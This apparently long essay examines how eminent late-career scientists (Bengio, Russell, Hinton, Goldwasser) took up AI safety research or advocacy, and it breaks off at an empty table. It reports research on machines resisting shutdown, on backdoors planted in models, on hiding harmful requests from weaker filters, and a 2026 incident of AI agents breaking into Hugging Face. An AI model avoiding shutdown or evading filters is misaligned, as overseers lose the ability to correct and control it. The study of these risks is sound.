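They expect R to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually damages 100 healthy users. The guardrail would have to misjudge about 100 important moments for each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

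Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure depends almost entirely on treating the errors as independent. If 1% of Predictors treated emotional dependence on a chatbot as harmless, and this one mistake caused all 10,000 errors, the dangerous share would be 1 in 100. Bengio and colleagues accept in an appendix that the rarity could disappear if harmful errors lie in directions that training hardly penalises.

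They argue that C should be small because training never rewards consequences and so gives dangerous Predictors no direct advantage. It could still favour them by accident. Researchers could look for dangerous Predictors among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

Even a perfect Predictor might not be safe, because small risks can add up. If each of 1,000 answers raised the odds of harm by 1% and the increases compounded, the odds would end up about 21,000 times higher. Bengio and colleagues therefore add the condition that the guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable if the Predictor gave ideal answers. They also assume that nobody has chosen the data or the starting assumptions to steer the system towards harm.

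Another difficulty is eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it internally represents as true. Scientist AI would partly address this by writing out intermediate statements and using their probabilities to reach its answer, but a network might still hold information that can't be expressed in words. The argument also doesn't cover misuse by people, errors caused by too little data or computing power, or groups of Predictors that interact.

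### Criticism and missing experiments

One objection is that a predictor can easily be turned into an agent. A program that only scores chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as other software plays the move with the highest score. Bengio told Wiblin that LawZero could build agents in a similar way, using the Predictor to identify which actions would achieve a user's goal safely. He thinks much the same mathematics can show that these agents are safe, but the July 2026 paper leaves such agents to future work. This is a large gap because most AI companies want to sell agents.

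*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the concern that Bengio hasn't thought through the consequences of his proposal succeeding. He has considered at least one of them. He told Wiblin that someone could deliberately remove the guardrail, and that he now thinks a catastrophe is more likely to come from people using AI to concentrate power than from accidental loss of control.

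Wiblin also mentions critics who fear that Scientist AI will arrive too late. Bengio has said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the AI it monitors, so LawZero has to keep up with companies that spend far more. Bengio and colleagues specify that the Predictor shouldn't start from an existing language model, so LawZero would have to train it from scratch. A full-scale version would cost billions of dollars. Although LawZero could reuse many existing techniques and much of the data, and could get early evidence by adapting existing models, even C$300 million would pay for only a demonstration.

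There is little experimental evidence so far. The 2024 guardrail paper included a small simulation in which an agent chose between gambles that could set off an explosion. The July 2026 paper consists of proofs and arguments. It describes what the software for separating claims from facts must do, but gives no algorithm for it. An experimental paper listed on LawZero's research page reports that existing language models can detect when someone has disturbed their internal calculations, often with perfect accuracy. This result is relevant to whether a model could tell that it is in training, but the paper doesn't test Scientist AI. LawZero apparently hasn't yet published results from a trained Predictor.

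### Bengio's own share

LawZero credits Bengio with the idea of Scientist AI. He told Wiblin that he had become more optimistic mostly because of about eight months of his own mathematical work, in which he turned intuitions into precise conditions. He said he spends nearly all his time on the project, apart from his policy work. He is the first of 16 authors on the 2026 paper. This suggests that he does much of the thinking himself rather than just lending his name to other people's work.

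Bengio had a lot of help, though. The second author, Oliver Richardson, had already developed a theory of how to train a model by removing inconsistencies from its beliefs, partly in his doctoral work at Cornell. Ten of the 16 authors were at LawZero, and the rest were at universities and Arb Research, a research company. Since at least 2012, researchers had also been studying how to contain an AI that only answers questions. Others might eventually have written parts of the paper without Bengio, but they probably couldn't have raised the money to test its ideas.

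Bengio's record is much closer to a mid-career recruit's than to Hinton's, which suggests that having a research group matters more than being young. This is only one case, and LawZero is a new group rather than his old one. But LawZero grew out of Mila, the institute he founded, and BetaKit reports that many LawZero researchers have connections to Mila, so he already had a pool of likely recruits when he started the nonprofit.

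### Russell's assistance games

In 2014 Russell described to GiveWell the problem of how to write down a safe goal. His main idea in response is that a machine should be uncertain what people want and learn it from their behaviour. In 2016 his PhD student Dylan Hadfield-Menell worked out the mathematics with Russell and two Berkeley colleagues, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

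Researchers now call this an assistance game. Its two players, a person and a machine, receive the same payoff, which depends on what the person wants. Only the person knows what that is, so the machine does better by watching the person for clues, and the person does better by teaching it. Russell was building on methods for inferring goals from behaviour that he and Andrew Ng had published in 2000. Like many of the mid-career recruits, he changed the problem he worked on more than the methods he used.

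The same four researchers showed later in 2016, in *The Off-Switch Game*, why uncertainty can make a machine accept being switched off. Suppose a household robot is about to throw away a pile of papers. It calculates a 60% chance that they are rubbish, in which case clearing them is worth 10 points to the owner. There is a 40% chance that the owner wants them, in which case throwing them away costs 8 points. The robot has three options:

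- If it throws the papers away at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it announces its plan and lets the owner switch it off, the value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Letting the owner decide is best because the owner stops the robot only when it is about to do harm. More generally, if U is the unknown value of an action, then

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

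The left side is the expected value of letting a person who makes no mistakes decide, and the right side is the highest expected value the machine can get by deciding alone. The two are equal only if the machine is already sure whether the action is good or bad.

Real people make mistakes, which weakens the result as the robot becomes more confident. The table uses the same payoffs to show how often the owner can choose wrongly before the robot does better by acting alone.

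| Robot's estimate that the papers are rubbish | Value of acting at once | Value of letting an owner who never errs decide | Owner's error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.8 | 6.0 | 35% |
| 80% | 6.4 | 8.0 | 17% |
| 95% | 9.1 | 9.5 | 4% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0% |

A robot that is 95% sure it is right should ignore an owner who is wrong 1 time in 20. This would be fine if its estimate were sound, but its confidence could come from its designers' mistake. Yudkowsky has similarly objected that a machine that has learned all it can about human wishes no longer has a reason to defer, even if it has learned the wrong thing. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* gives examples of programming errors that lead a machine to ignore a shutdown command.

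*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by researchers at Russell's centre, shows another limit. The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant to the decision. If the machine has information the person lacks, it can sometimes do better by avoiding shutdown, even when the person is perfectly rational. This matters because an advanced AI would often know things its users didn't.

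### What the Berkeley centre has done since

Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI in August 2016 with a grant of about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy, which gave about $11 million more in 2021. For years researchers studied assistance games only in simple settings, because the machine has to plan while considering a huge number of possible goals. Meanwhile, companies trained their chatbots on human ratings, which was much easier to do at scale.

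In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Russell and colleagues made the approach work in a more complicated setting, the video game Minecraft. Their assistant helps a person build a house without knowing which of more than 10^400 possible designs the person wants. It uses a neural network to predict the person's next actions and likely goal, then plans ahead. In tests, people who worked with it needed significantly fewer actions to finish a building. This shows assistance games can work beyond toy problems, but building a house in Minecraft is still much simpler than the tasks people give to a chatbot.

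Adam Gleave, one of Russell's PhD students at the centre, also helped lead research that found a serious weakness in KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. The team trained an opponent that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games by steering it into unusual positions, although the opponent otherwise played poorly. An AI can therefore be superhuman on average and still fail badly against someone who looks for its weaknesses.

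The centre's graduates may be its most important product. Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT, where he has his own students. Rohin Shah went on to lead alignment research at Google DeepMind, and Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does safety research and organises workshops. Bengio presented the case for Scientist AI at a FAR.AI event, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. Michael Cohen, who worked with Bengio on the 2024 guardrail and the 2026 paper, was a researcher at Russell's centre.

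Not all of this is due to Russell. Some of these students already cared about AI risk and chose Berkeley because it had a place for them. They would probably have found another way into the field. But in 2016 very few universities let students write a PhD on alignment, so the centre probably made more of a difference than a similar one would today.

### Hinton's suggestions

Hinton was still doing technical research shortly before he turned to AI risk. In December 2022 he published the forward-forward algorithm, which trains neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method he had helped popularise. He wanted, in part, to make learning possible on cheap, low-power hardware, even though what one machine learned couldn't be copied to another. He came to think that ordinary digital systems had a great advantage because thousands of copies can share what each one learns.

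Since 2023 his best-known proposal for making AI safe has been to give it maternal instincts. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. He wants researchers to build AI systems that care about people as a mother cares about her child. He said he didn't know how to do this technically.

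Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, replied that Hinton's proposal was a simplified version of something he himself had proposed for years. LeCun wants to design AI systems that can only pursue the objectives people give them, within built-in limits that include empathy and submission to humans. His proposal at least specifies a type of design, which Hinton's does not.

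The maternal idea also faces the difficulty Russell described in 2014, because someone would have to specify what it means to care. Mothers often overrule their babies, usually for good reasons. An AI that treated adults this way might be kind, but they would not control it. Hinton's proposal also conflicts with Bengio's, because Hinton wants AI to be strongly attached to people, while Bengio wants the core of the system to have no preferences about the world.

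Hinton was also a lead author of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), a paper in *Science* with Bengio, Russell and others. It lists technical problems that need work, such as overseeing systems more capable than people, but doesn't offer a new method. It also recommends that companies spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

None of Hinton's suggestions seems to have become a research programme under his direction. He told *MIT Technology Review* in 2023 that he was getting too old for technical work that required remembering lots of details, and he has put most of his effort into public warnings. He also no longer had a large group to hand the ideas to. His age and the lack of a group both seem to have mattered, but we can't tell from his case which mattered more.

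### Goldwasser's cryptography of AI

Shafi Goldwasser won the 2012 Turing Award for her work in cryptography. In 2022, 38 years after finishing her PhD, she published an argument about hidden backdoors in neural networks. She has since published several more results on whether people can trust an AI system they can't fully inspect.

In 2024, Goldwasser and colleagues showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. In a simple linear case, suppose a model should triple any number it receives, but its maker has planted a wrong answer at 10. A user who wants the answer for 10 can pick a random number, say 4, enter 14 and 4 separately, and subtract the results to get 42 − 12 = 30. The user never enters 10, so the model doesn't return the planted answer. The method requires the correct answers to have a simple mathematical structure,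 which nobody has shown for the tasks that language models do.

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues propose that a model should prove each of its answers. They trained a small model to find the largest number that divides two others and to prove its answer correct. For 12 and 18, the answer is 6. The proof is that 6 divides both numbers and that 18 − 12 = 6, so any number that divides both must also divide 6. A simple program can check the proof without trusting the model. However, few real requests have answers that a program can check this way.

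The result most relevant to LawZero came in 2025, when Ball, Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no filter with much less computing power than the model can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. An attacker can hide a request inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. This supports Bengio's view that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it monitors, and it makes low-compute guardrails look less promising.

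Goldwasser, like Zico Kolter, may not count as a convert, because her old subject expanded to include AI. But her work shows that someone almost 40 years past the PhD can still prove new results about AI safety. It also fits the evidence from Hill and colleagues that researchers do better when they stay close to what they know.

### Whether late-career recruits need an institution

Russell and Bengio have led the largest technical programmes among these recruits, and each founded an institution. The dates complicate the conclusion that eminent scientists become productive in alignment by founding one.

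| Recruit | First main technical result | Lag | Institution founded for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | assistance games, June 2016 | up to 3 years | Center for Human-Compatible AI, August 2016 |
| Bengio | Bayesian guardrail, August 2024 | about 18 months | LawZero, June 2025 |
| Goldwasser | hidden backdoors, April 2022 | no clear start | none |
| Hinton | none so far | – | none |

Russell and Bengio each worked out a main idea with students and colleagues before founding an institution, which then supplied the people and money to develop it. Aaronson's grant for his Texas group also came after his first results. The main difference is scale, since fame helps a late-career scientist raise tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

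Goldwasser needed no new institution because she could work on proofs with a few collaborators and a university post. Bengio could have written much of his theory the same way, but he needs engineers and a great deal of computing power to find out whether a Predictor works. Whether a recruit needs a new institution therefore depends more on the kind of research than on age.

Hinton's case fits the pattern but doesn't prove that an institution would have made him productive. He could almost certainly have raised the money for one, but he seems not to have wanted to run a research programme. That choice may explain both his lack of an institution and his lack of technical output. Similarly, Russell and Bengio may have founded institutions because they already intended to do research.

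An institution built around one person's idea is also a risk for its funders. If the conditions behind Scientist AI don't hold, much of LawZero's money will have gone to an approach that doesn't work. The same sum could have paid for dozens of professors to try different approaches. Bengio will be 70 in 2034, and LawZero may need a successor to him before its work is finished. Russell's centre has had ten years to train people who can continue without him, and many of those people no longer work on assistance games.

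## Whether and why late-career converts turn to public advocacy

Since 2023 Hinton has mostly warned people about AI, while Bengio has combined warnings with research. Among the eminent scientists who signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, advocacy is slightly more common than technical work on alignment. These scientists clearly do less technical work than the mid-career professors who signed, but the evidence that they do more advocacy is weak. Fame and the lack of a research group seem to explain the pattern better than age does.

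### Counting the signatories

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists each signatory's name and job. The counts here cover only the several hundred names the page shows before the reader has to click for more. Six of these signatories now hold a Turing Award or a Nobel Prize. Five of them, Hinton, Bengio, Martin Hellman, Joseph Sifakis and Andrew Barto, were more than 30 years past the PhD when they signed, though Barto had not yet won his Turing Award. The sixth, Demis Hassabis, heads Google DeepMind and isn't late-career, since he finished his PhD in 2009.

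Bengio is the only one of the five who has clearly published technical work on alignment since the statement. Sifakis has published on testing self-driving systems, which continues the verification research that won him his award. He counts only if alignment includes the safety of such systems. Hinton has made suggestions but hasn't developed them. Hellman, who helped invent public-key cryptography, and Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, don't seem to have published any alignment research.

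For a mid-career comparison, the page classes nine people as AI scientists and describes them as associate professors of computer science. Since this rank usually comes with tenure, it is a rough sign of being mid-career, although Sam Bowman was still slightly too junior. At least six of the nine have published technical work on alignment since the statement:

- Bowman, David Duvenaud and Roger Grosse worked on the sabotage tests at Anthropic.
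- Anca Dragan worked with Russell on the assistant that builds houses in Minecraft.
- Scott Niekum studies how AI systems can learn from human preferences safely.
- Vincent Corruble helped develop a benchmark for the safeguards around language models.

The other three are arguable. Jeff Clune mostly studies AI systems that keep inventing new things, Brian Ziebart studies how machines learn from human demonstrations, and Roman Yampolskiy argues that people won't be able to control a superintelligent AI.

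| Group | People | Clear technical work | With arguable cases | Prominent advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-career laureates | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Associate professors of computer science | 9 | 6 | 9 | 2 |

The advocates are Hinton and Bengio in the first group, and Yampolskiy and Duvenaud in the second.

Everyone on the list chose to make a public statement about AI risk, so the list over-represents advocates in both groups, and the rate in either group is weak evidence about scientists in general. Only the difference between the groups is informative. For technical work the difference is large, at 20% of the laureates against 67% of the other group, but the groups are tiny. If career stage made no difference, the laureates would still have one or none of the seven clear cases about 13% of the time by chance.

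The difference in advocacy is 40% against 22%. If one more associate professor became a prominent advocate, it would nearly disappear.

The two groups probably also had different reasons for signing. Some of the associate professors already worked on alignment, as Dragan had since at least 2016, so they were not converts. The organisers had an obvious reason to want laureates from any field. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and Hellman together as Turing Award winners, although Hellman is a cryptographer. Of the three laureates whom the page classes as AI scientists, one has done clear technical work.

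Whether the laureates publish technical work on alignment seems to depend more on whether they have retired than on their age. The page describes Hinton, Hellman and Barto as emeritus professors, and none of them has published clear technical work on alignment. Bengio and Sifakis hold current posts. Bengio has published such work, and so, arguably, has Sifakis, who is about a year older than Hinton.

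### Hinton's reasons for leaving Google

Hinton resigned from Google at the end of April 2023, aged 75, and the news came out within days. Reports of his reasons differed. According to Fortune (2023), Hinton said in interviews that he had resigned specifically to share his concerns about AI. But in *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023), interviewed on the day of the announcement, he called his reasons complicated and gave three. He was finding technical work harder because it requires remembering fine details. He wanted to praise Google's past conduct, which would be more credible from outside the company. He also thought that anyone who works for an organisation censors themselves, even if nobody tells them to.

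Hinton gave a simpler account in an oral-history interview with the University of Edinburgh (June 2024). He said that he left Google because he was old, that he used the opportunity to warn about AI, and that he had talked to the media a lot since.

The order of events matters for the advocacy claim. If Hinton left in order to warn people, age might have had little to do with his retirement or his advocacy. If he was leaving anyway, retirement made the advocacy easier. Hinton's own accounts mostly support a mixture of the two. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that, at a conference that same week, he again gave age as part of the reason, along with a change of mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence.

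Hinton told Lazarus that for 49 of his 50 years in the field, he had believed brains were better than digital systems. He was shocked when a Google language model could explain why a joke was funny. If he hadn't changed his mind, he might have retired quietly, as most scientists do.

### Declining capacity for detailed work

The simplest explanation for late-career advocacy is that research gets harder with age, while public speaking gets harder more slowly or not at all. A scientist who can no longer keep track of a complicated experiment can still explain in an interview why AI might be dangerous. If this is the main cause, we would expect scientists to move towards advocacy gradually, and those still good at detailed work to mostly stay in research.

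Hinton's remark about fine details is direct evidence, but it is a self-assessment. Other facts suggest his ability hadn't fallen very far. He published a new learning algorithm only five months before he resigned. In the Edinburgh interview, aged 76, he talked about a program he wrote in 1973 that let a neural network interrupt one task, do another and return to the first. He had found an old printout of it running and wanted to rebuild it in modern software so he could finally publish it.

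In *Age, Aging, and Age Structure in Science* (1972), the sociologists of science Robert Merton and Harriet Zuckerman divided scientific work into research, teaching, administration and gatekeeping, which means judging other people's papers, grants and careers. They argued that scientists tend to do less research and more of the other three as they get older, but that the most accomplished scientists tend to stay in research longest because they keep receiving prizes and recognition from colleagues for it.

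This only partly fits the claim that late-career converts turn to advocacy. It is normal for scientists to move away from research late in life, so Hinton's move isn't surprising. But eminent scientists should be the least likely to do so, and public campaigning isn't one of the four roles. Something other than ordinary ageing must therefore draw famous converts to advocacy.

Declining capacity also matters less to someone with a research group. The head of a group can choose the problem and judge the results while students remember the details. Bengio was 59 when he turned to AI risk, 16 years younger than Hinton was, so comparing the two doesn't separate the effect of having a group from the effect of age. Sifakis's case helps a little, since he is about Hinton's age and has kept publishing with younger coauthors.

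### Retirement and the employer

Retirement can turn a scientist towards advocacy in two ways. It makes public criticism easier by removing an employer who might object, and it makes research harder because the scientist usually loses their research group.

Hinton felt constrained by working at Google, though the company doesn't seem to have restricted what he could say. The Irish Times' *Why ‘godfather’ of AI Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak out* reports that in 2018 he objected to Google's work with the US military but didn't join the more than 4,000 colleagues who signed a letter of complaint. Instead, he spoke privately to Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder. Bengio told the newspaper that Hinton could have stayed at Google and spoken out, but was too loyal to do so.

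If employers affect whether scientists speak out, public warnings should increase sharply when a scientist leaves, rather than gradually with age. Hinton's case roughly fits this pattern. He told CBS News in March 2023, while still at Google, that AI might conceivably wipe out humanity. But he didn't sign that month's open letter calling for a pause, and he began to campaign only after he resigned.

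The same constraint could make mid-career recruits look less interested in advocacy than they are. Many work for AI companies, either on leave from a university or alongside a university post, and may be reluctant to criticise the company that pays them. Duvenaud took up the wider effects of AI on society after he returned to Toronto from Anthropic. Differences in employment may therefore explain some of the apparent difference in advocacy between older and younger recruits.

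Losing a research group probably has a more lasting effect. Hinton no longer had a large group in Toronto, and when he left Google, he lost colleagues who could have built and tested his ideas on large models. In retirement he was completely free to speak but had very little means of doing experiments. A professor with ten students has the means to do experiments but is less free to speak, because a month of interviews would take time away from the students.

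However, retirement doesn't turn most scientists into advocates. The statement's page lists 15 emeritus professors as AI scientists. Apart from Hinton, none seems to have become a prominent campaigner on extinction risk, although Barto criticised the careless release of AI systems when he won the Turing Award. The others were as free to speak as Hinton, but few had his audience.

### Fame and the demand for famous people

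A warning from Hinton reaches millions of people, while the same warning from an associate professor might reach a few thousand. Fame adds much less to the value of an hour of research, because a proof is equally correct whoever writes it. A famous scientist who wants to reduce the risk from AI could therefore reasonably choose advocacy even if their research ability hasn't declined.

The people who organise public statements clearly believe that famous names help. In May 2024, just before a summit on AI safety in Seoul, Hinton, Bengio and others published their paper on extreme risks in *Science*. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* publicised the paper by noting that its authors included the world's most-cited computer scientist, China's first Turing Award winner and a Nobel laureate in economics. These senior authors made the paper newsworthy, but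 the university offered interviews with Jan Brauner and Sören Mindermann, two much younger researchers who had helped lead the project.

Hinton's authority also suits his argument. He told the Edinburgh interviewer that he concentrated on the existential threat because people already recognised the other risks. Many critics said this one was science fiction, and that language models didn't understand anything. As a pioneer of neural networks, Hinton is unusually well placed to answer that objection, though less so to say how to solve the problem. Brown reports that Hinton wished he had a simple solution to promote but didn't, and wanted people to get together and think hard about whether one existed, so his advocacy is partly a request for others to do technical work.

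Fame should produce public speakers on every side of the debate, and this prediction holds up well. LeCun is about as famous among AI researchers as Hinton and Bengio, and he argues just as publicly that they are wrong about the danger. Fame should also have this effect at any age, but that is harder to test because few mid-career scientists are famous enough.

Hinton's own history suggests that fame may influence whether a researcher turns to public advocacy. In 1987, about ten years after his thesis, he left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada, partly because much of his funding came from the US military. He had a strong ethical objection and acted on it in mid-career, but he did not campaign. When he had an objection in 2023, he was famous and reporters were waiting to speak to him.

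Journalists and politicians also seek out famous scientists, who may become advocates mainly because they accept these requests. This demand should rise and fall with events, and it did rise after ChatGPT's release. Bengio and Russell testified together before a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. Hinton drew attention again when he won the Nobel Prize in 2024, and he used his banquet speech to call for research on how to stop AI systems from wanting to take control.

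In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Hinton briefed members of Congress behind closed doors at the Capitol. Asked how long they had to act, he answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" (NDTV Profit, *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, 2026). He called the break-in a little Chernobyl, and told reporters that AI had begun to design better AI and that development needed to slow down.

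Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, hosted this briefing and invited members of both parties. John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican who came, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS News in *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026). Kennedy said that even a 1% chance of AI becoming a superior species would be worth taking seriously, but that Congress wasn't ready to attempt a global solution. He had also asked the Senate to pass a bill to stop AI agents escaping human control, but another Republican, Rand Paul, blocked it.

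Fame can evidently get a scientist into the Capitol at a critical moment, but it doesn't ensure that both parties attend or that a law follows. SBS News also reports that leaders of both parties had reopened talks on AI regulation, which it attributes to the Hugging Face incident rather than the briefing. It is hard to tell how much Hinton contributed.

### Whether senior scientists in general do more public work

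*Scientists who engage with society perform better academically* (2008) offers some evidence on whether public work usually replaces research. Jensen, Rouquier and colleagues compared records of public talks, media work, teaching and industrial partnerships for several thousand researchers at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, with their publications and promotions. Researchers who did this outside work also tended to be more active academically, and the outside work had almost no effect on their careers, good or bad.

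Bentley and Kyvik (2011) surveyed academics in 13 countries for *Academic staff and public communication* and found that only a minority had written for the general public. On average, those who had done so held higher ranks and had published more scientific work than those who had not. The link between popular and scientific publishing appeared in every country and field.

Both studies support the idea that senior people do more public work, but they suggest that this work usually accompanies research instead of replacing it. On this evidence, Bengio, who does both, is more typical than Hinton.

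The surveys are a limited guide to advocacy about AI. Writing a popular magazine article about black holes takes a few days, while a campaign to change the law can take over a scientist's working life. Neither study followed people who had given up one subject to campaign about another. Higher-ranking scientists also tend to be older, have more funding and receive more invitations, so a link with rank can't show which of these matters.

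### How Bengio does both

The British government announced at a summit in Bletchley Park in November 2023 that Bengio would lead an international report on the risks of advanced AI. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025. About 100 experts contributed to it. Its advisory panel had representatives nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. A second edition followed in February 2026.

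The report summarises evidence on what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how well safeguards work. Its purpose is to inform governments, but it doesn't recommend particular policies, so it is closer to a scientific review than to a campaign. Bengio also campaigns. He signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, and in October 2025 he and Hinton signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

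Bengio did much of this while working on the theory behind Scientist AI and setting up LawZero. The two kinds of work help each other to some extent, because leading a review of safety research requires knowing the literature, and advising governments makes it easier to ask them for money. He also has help with both, since a team of researchers writes most of the safety report and LawZero's staff work on the technical programme.

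Bengio's case counts against treating advocacy and research as strict alternatives. It also weakens the idea that fame alone pulls scientists out of research, since he is in nearly as much demand as Hinton. Demand seems to crowd out research mainly when a scientist has nobody to share the work with.

Bengio also started with a technical idea, whereas Hinton had none to offer when he left Google. Without a problem to work on, even a large group might not have helped Hinton much.

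### Too little time to learn a field

Late-career scientists may turn to advocacy because a public warning can have an effect within days, while research takes longer. A scientist with five working years left might avoid a field that takes three years to learn. If this explains advocacy, scientists should be more likely to choose it over research when they have fewer working years left, except those whose existing skills transfer directly.

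Hinton and Bengio fit this explanation, since Bengio had many more working years left than Hinton. Goldwasser fits the exception, because she could apply her cryptography to AI without learning a new field. But Hinton already knew more about neural networks than almost anyone. He would have had to learn the alignment literature, though he has never relied much on reading. He told the Edinburgh interviewer that he prefers to try a problem before looking at how others solved it, and that he keeps up with neuroscience largely by talking to a friend who has read everything.

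Changing fields is easier for a researcher who has time to change again, which someone who moves at 75 probably doesn't. Hinton's PhD supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, was an eminent chemist who, according to Hinton, switched to neural networks at about 40 and did important work on memory with David Willshaw. Around 1972 he decided that neural networks were the wrong approach and switched again, to AI based on symbols and rules.

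The pace of AI progress can also leave a researcher short of time. If Hinton is right that lawmakers have about a year, a new research programme would probably produce its first result too late to guide them. Even Bengio, who had a research group, needed about 18 months. This would be a reason to choose advocacy at any age. But it can't explain Hinton's original decision, because in 2023 he told Lazarus that AI might become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years.

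### Scientists the public doesn't see

Some of the apparent link between age and advocacy could come from publicity, since Goldwasser's proofs get far less attention than Hinton's warnings.

If publicity fully explained the gap between the two groups, the gap would disappear in a sample chosen without regard to who speaks in public. The signatories are not such a sample, and the names counted here don't include Goldwasser. Adding her to the laureates would raise their share with clear technical work from one in five to two in six, still only half the rate among the associate professors. But adding only her isn't a fair correction, because there must also be mid-career researchers who work on alignment and didn't sign.

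A fairer test would start with everyone who won a Turing Award before 2023 and check whether each took up advocacy or alignment research. Most of them probably did neither. The advocacy claim covers only converts, and most eminent scientists never convert.

### The nuclear physicists

Physicists who campaigned for arms control after helping to build the atomic bomb are the most common precedent for scientists who warn about AI. The Center for AI Safety quoted Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, in its press release. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said people now needed to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the bomb. The table lists one early step that each of six well-known physicists took into arms control.

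| Physicist | Doctorate | Early step | Years since doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | 1905 | chaired a committee of atomic scientists, 1946 | 41 |
| James Franck | 1906 | led a report against a surprise atomic attack on Japan, 1945 | 39 |
| Leo Szilard | 1922 | organised a petition to the US president, 1945 | 23 |
| Robert Oppenheimer | 1927 | helped write a plan for international control, 1946 | 19 |
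| Hans Bethe | 1928 | opposed the hydrogen bomb, 1950 | 22 |
| Joseph Rotblat | 1938 | signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, 1955 | 17 |

Four of the six were 17 to 23 years past the doctorate, which is mid-career by the definition used for AI recruits. Many of the less famous campaigners were younger, since Los Alamos had employed a lot of people in their twenties. These six aren't a representative sample, but they show that scientists don't need to be near retirement to take up advocacy.

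The physicists' later careers were also mixed. Bethe continued his physics research into old age, and in 1958 he took part in talks in Geneva, both technical and diplomatic, on how to detect nuclear tests. Rotblat moved into medical physics and helped run the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Szilard turned to biology. Hellman, the cryptographer who signed the 2023 statement, began campaigning against nuclear war in the 1980s, less than 20 years after his PhD.

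Secrecy kept many Manhattan Project physicists from speaking publicly during the war, much as loyalty to Google later held Hinton back. Franck's report and Szilard's petition were both confidential. After the war, scientists from the project formed associations and openly lobbied Congress. Organisers wanted famous names then too, and nine of the 11 signatories of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto already had a Nobel Prize.

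The comparison with nuclear physicists suggests that advocates tend to be the people who built the technology, whatever their age when it becomes alarming. Nuclear weapons were built within seven years of the discovery of fission, when many of the leading physicists were in their thirties and forties. Neural networks took about half a century to become powerful, and by then their best-known pioneers were old. This slow progress may be the main reason Hinton became an advocate late in life.

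Advocacy was the obvious contribution for physicists in 1945, because the danger was that governments would use the atomic bomb as intended, and a better design couldn't prevent that. AI researchers can also try to make the technology itself safer, so the physicists' choices are an imperfect guide to theirs.

### Which explanations fit best

Fame and the demand it creates best explain who becomes a prominent advocate. They explain why Hinton differs from the other emeritus professors who signed the statement, why LeCun's disagreement is equally public, and why laureates were chosen to sign manifestos in both 1955 and 2023. This explanation also fits the mid-career physicists, whose standing came from the bomb rather than their age.

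Bengio had a research group and a technical idea ready to develop, which explains better than fame does why he continued technical work and Hinton gave it up. Hinton's departure from Google explains when he began to campaign. His difficulty with fine details probably made research less attractive to him, but the evidence is mostly his own word, and the difficulty would have mattered less if he had still had students. The shortage of working years is the hardest explanation to test because the recruits with the fewest years left usually also lack a research group.

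Late-career converts don't necessarily become advocates, and those who do often have good reasons. David Krueger and Roman Yampolskiy became advocates much earlier in their careers, without a top prize. Advocacy therefore doesn't require fame, which mostly determines how many people listen.

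## A worked comparison, and how the time left changes it

For a funder who wants technical research, approaching a mid-career professor is usually worth more than approaching a famous late-career scientist, unless the scientist has a good chance of founding an institute. With the illustrative numbers below, approaching the scientist is the better choice only if that chance is at least 37% when human research on alignment matters for another 3 years, or at least 57% when it matters for another 15. Experts disagree by decades about how soon AI systems will take over the research.

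### One formula for three recruits

This formula estimates how much technical work a funder can expect from approaching one person:

V = p × f × g × c × (1 − k) × Y

V is in researcher-years, each equal to a year of full-time work by someone who already knows alignment. The other letters are:

- p, the chance that the person converts
- f, the share of their group's work that becomes technical alignment research
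- g, the number of people in the group
- c, the additional share, meaning the part of that alignment work nobody would have done without the recruit
- k, the share of output lost by changing field
- Y, the number of useful years

Y is the recruit's remaining working years or the horizon, whichever is smaller, minus the lag. The horizon is the number of years in which human alignment research still makes a difference, and the lag is the time from conversion to the first useful technical result. If the lag is longer than the time available, Y is zero.

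All the inputs in this table are illustrative.

| Recruit | p | f | g | c | k | Years left | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
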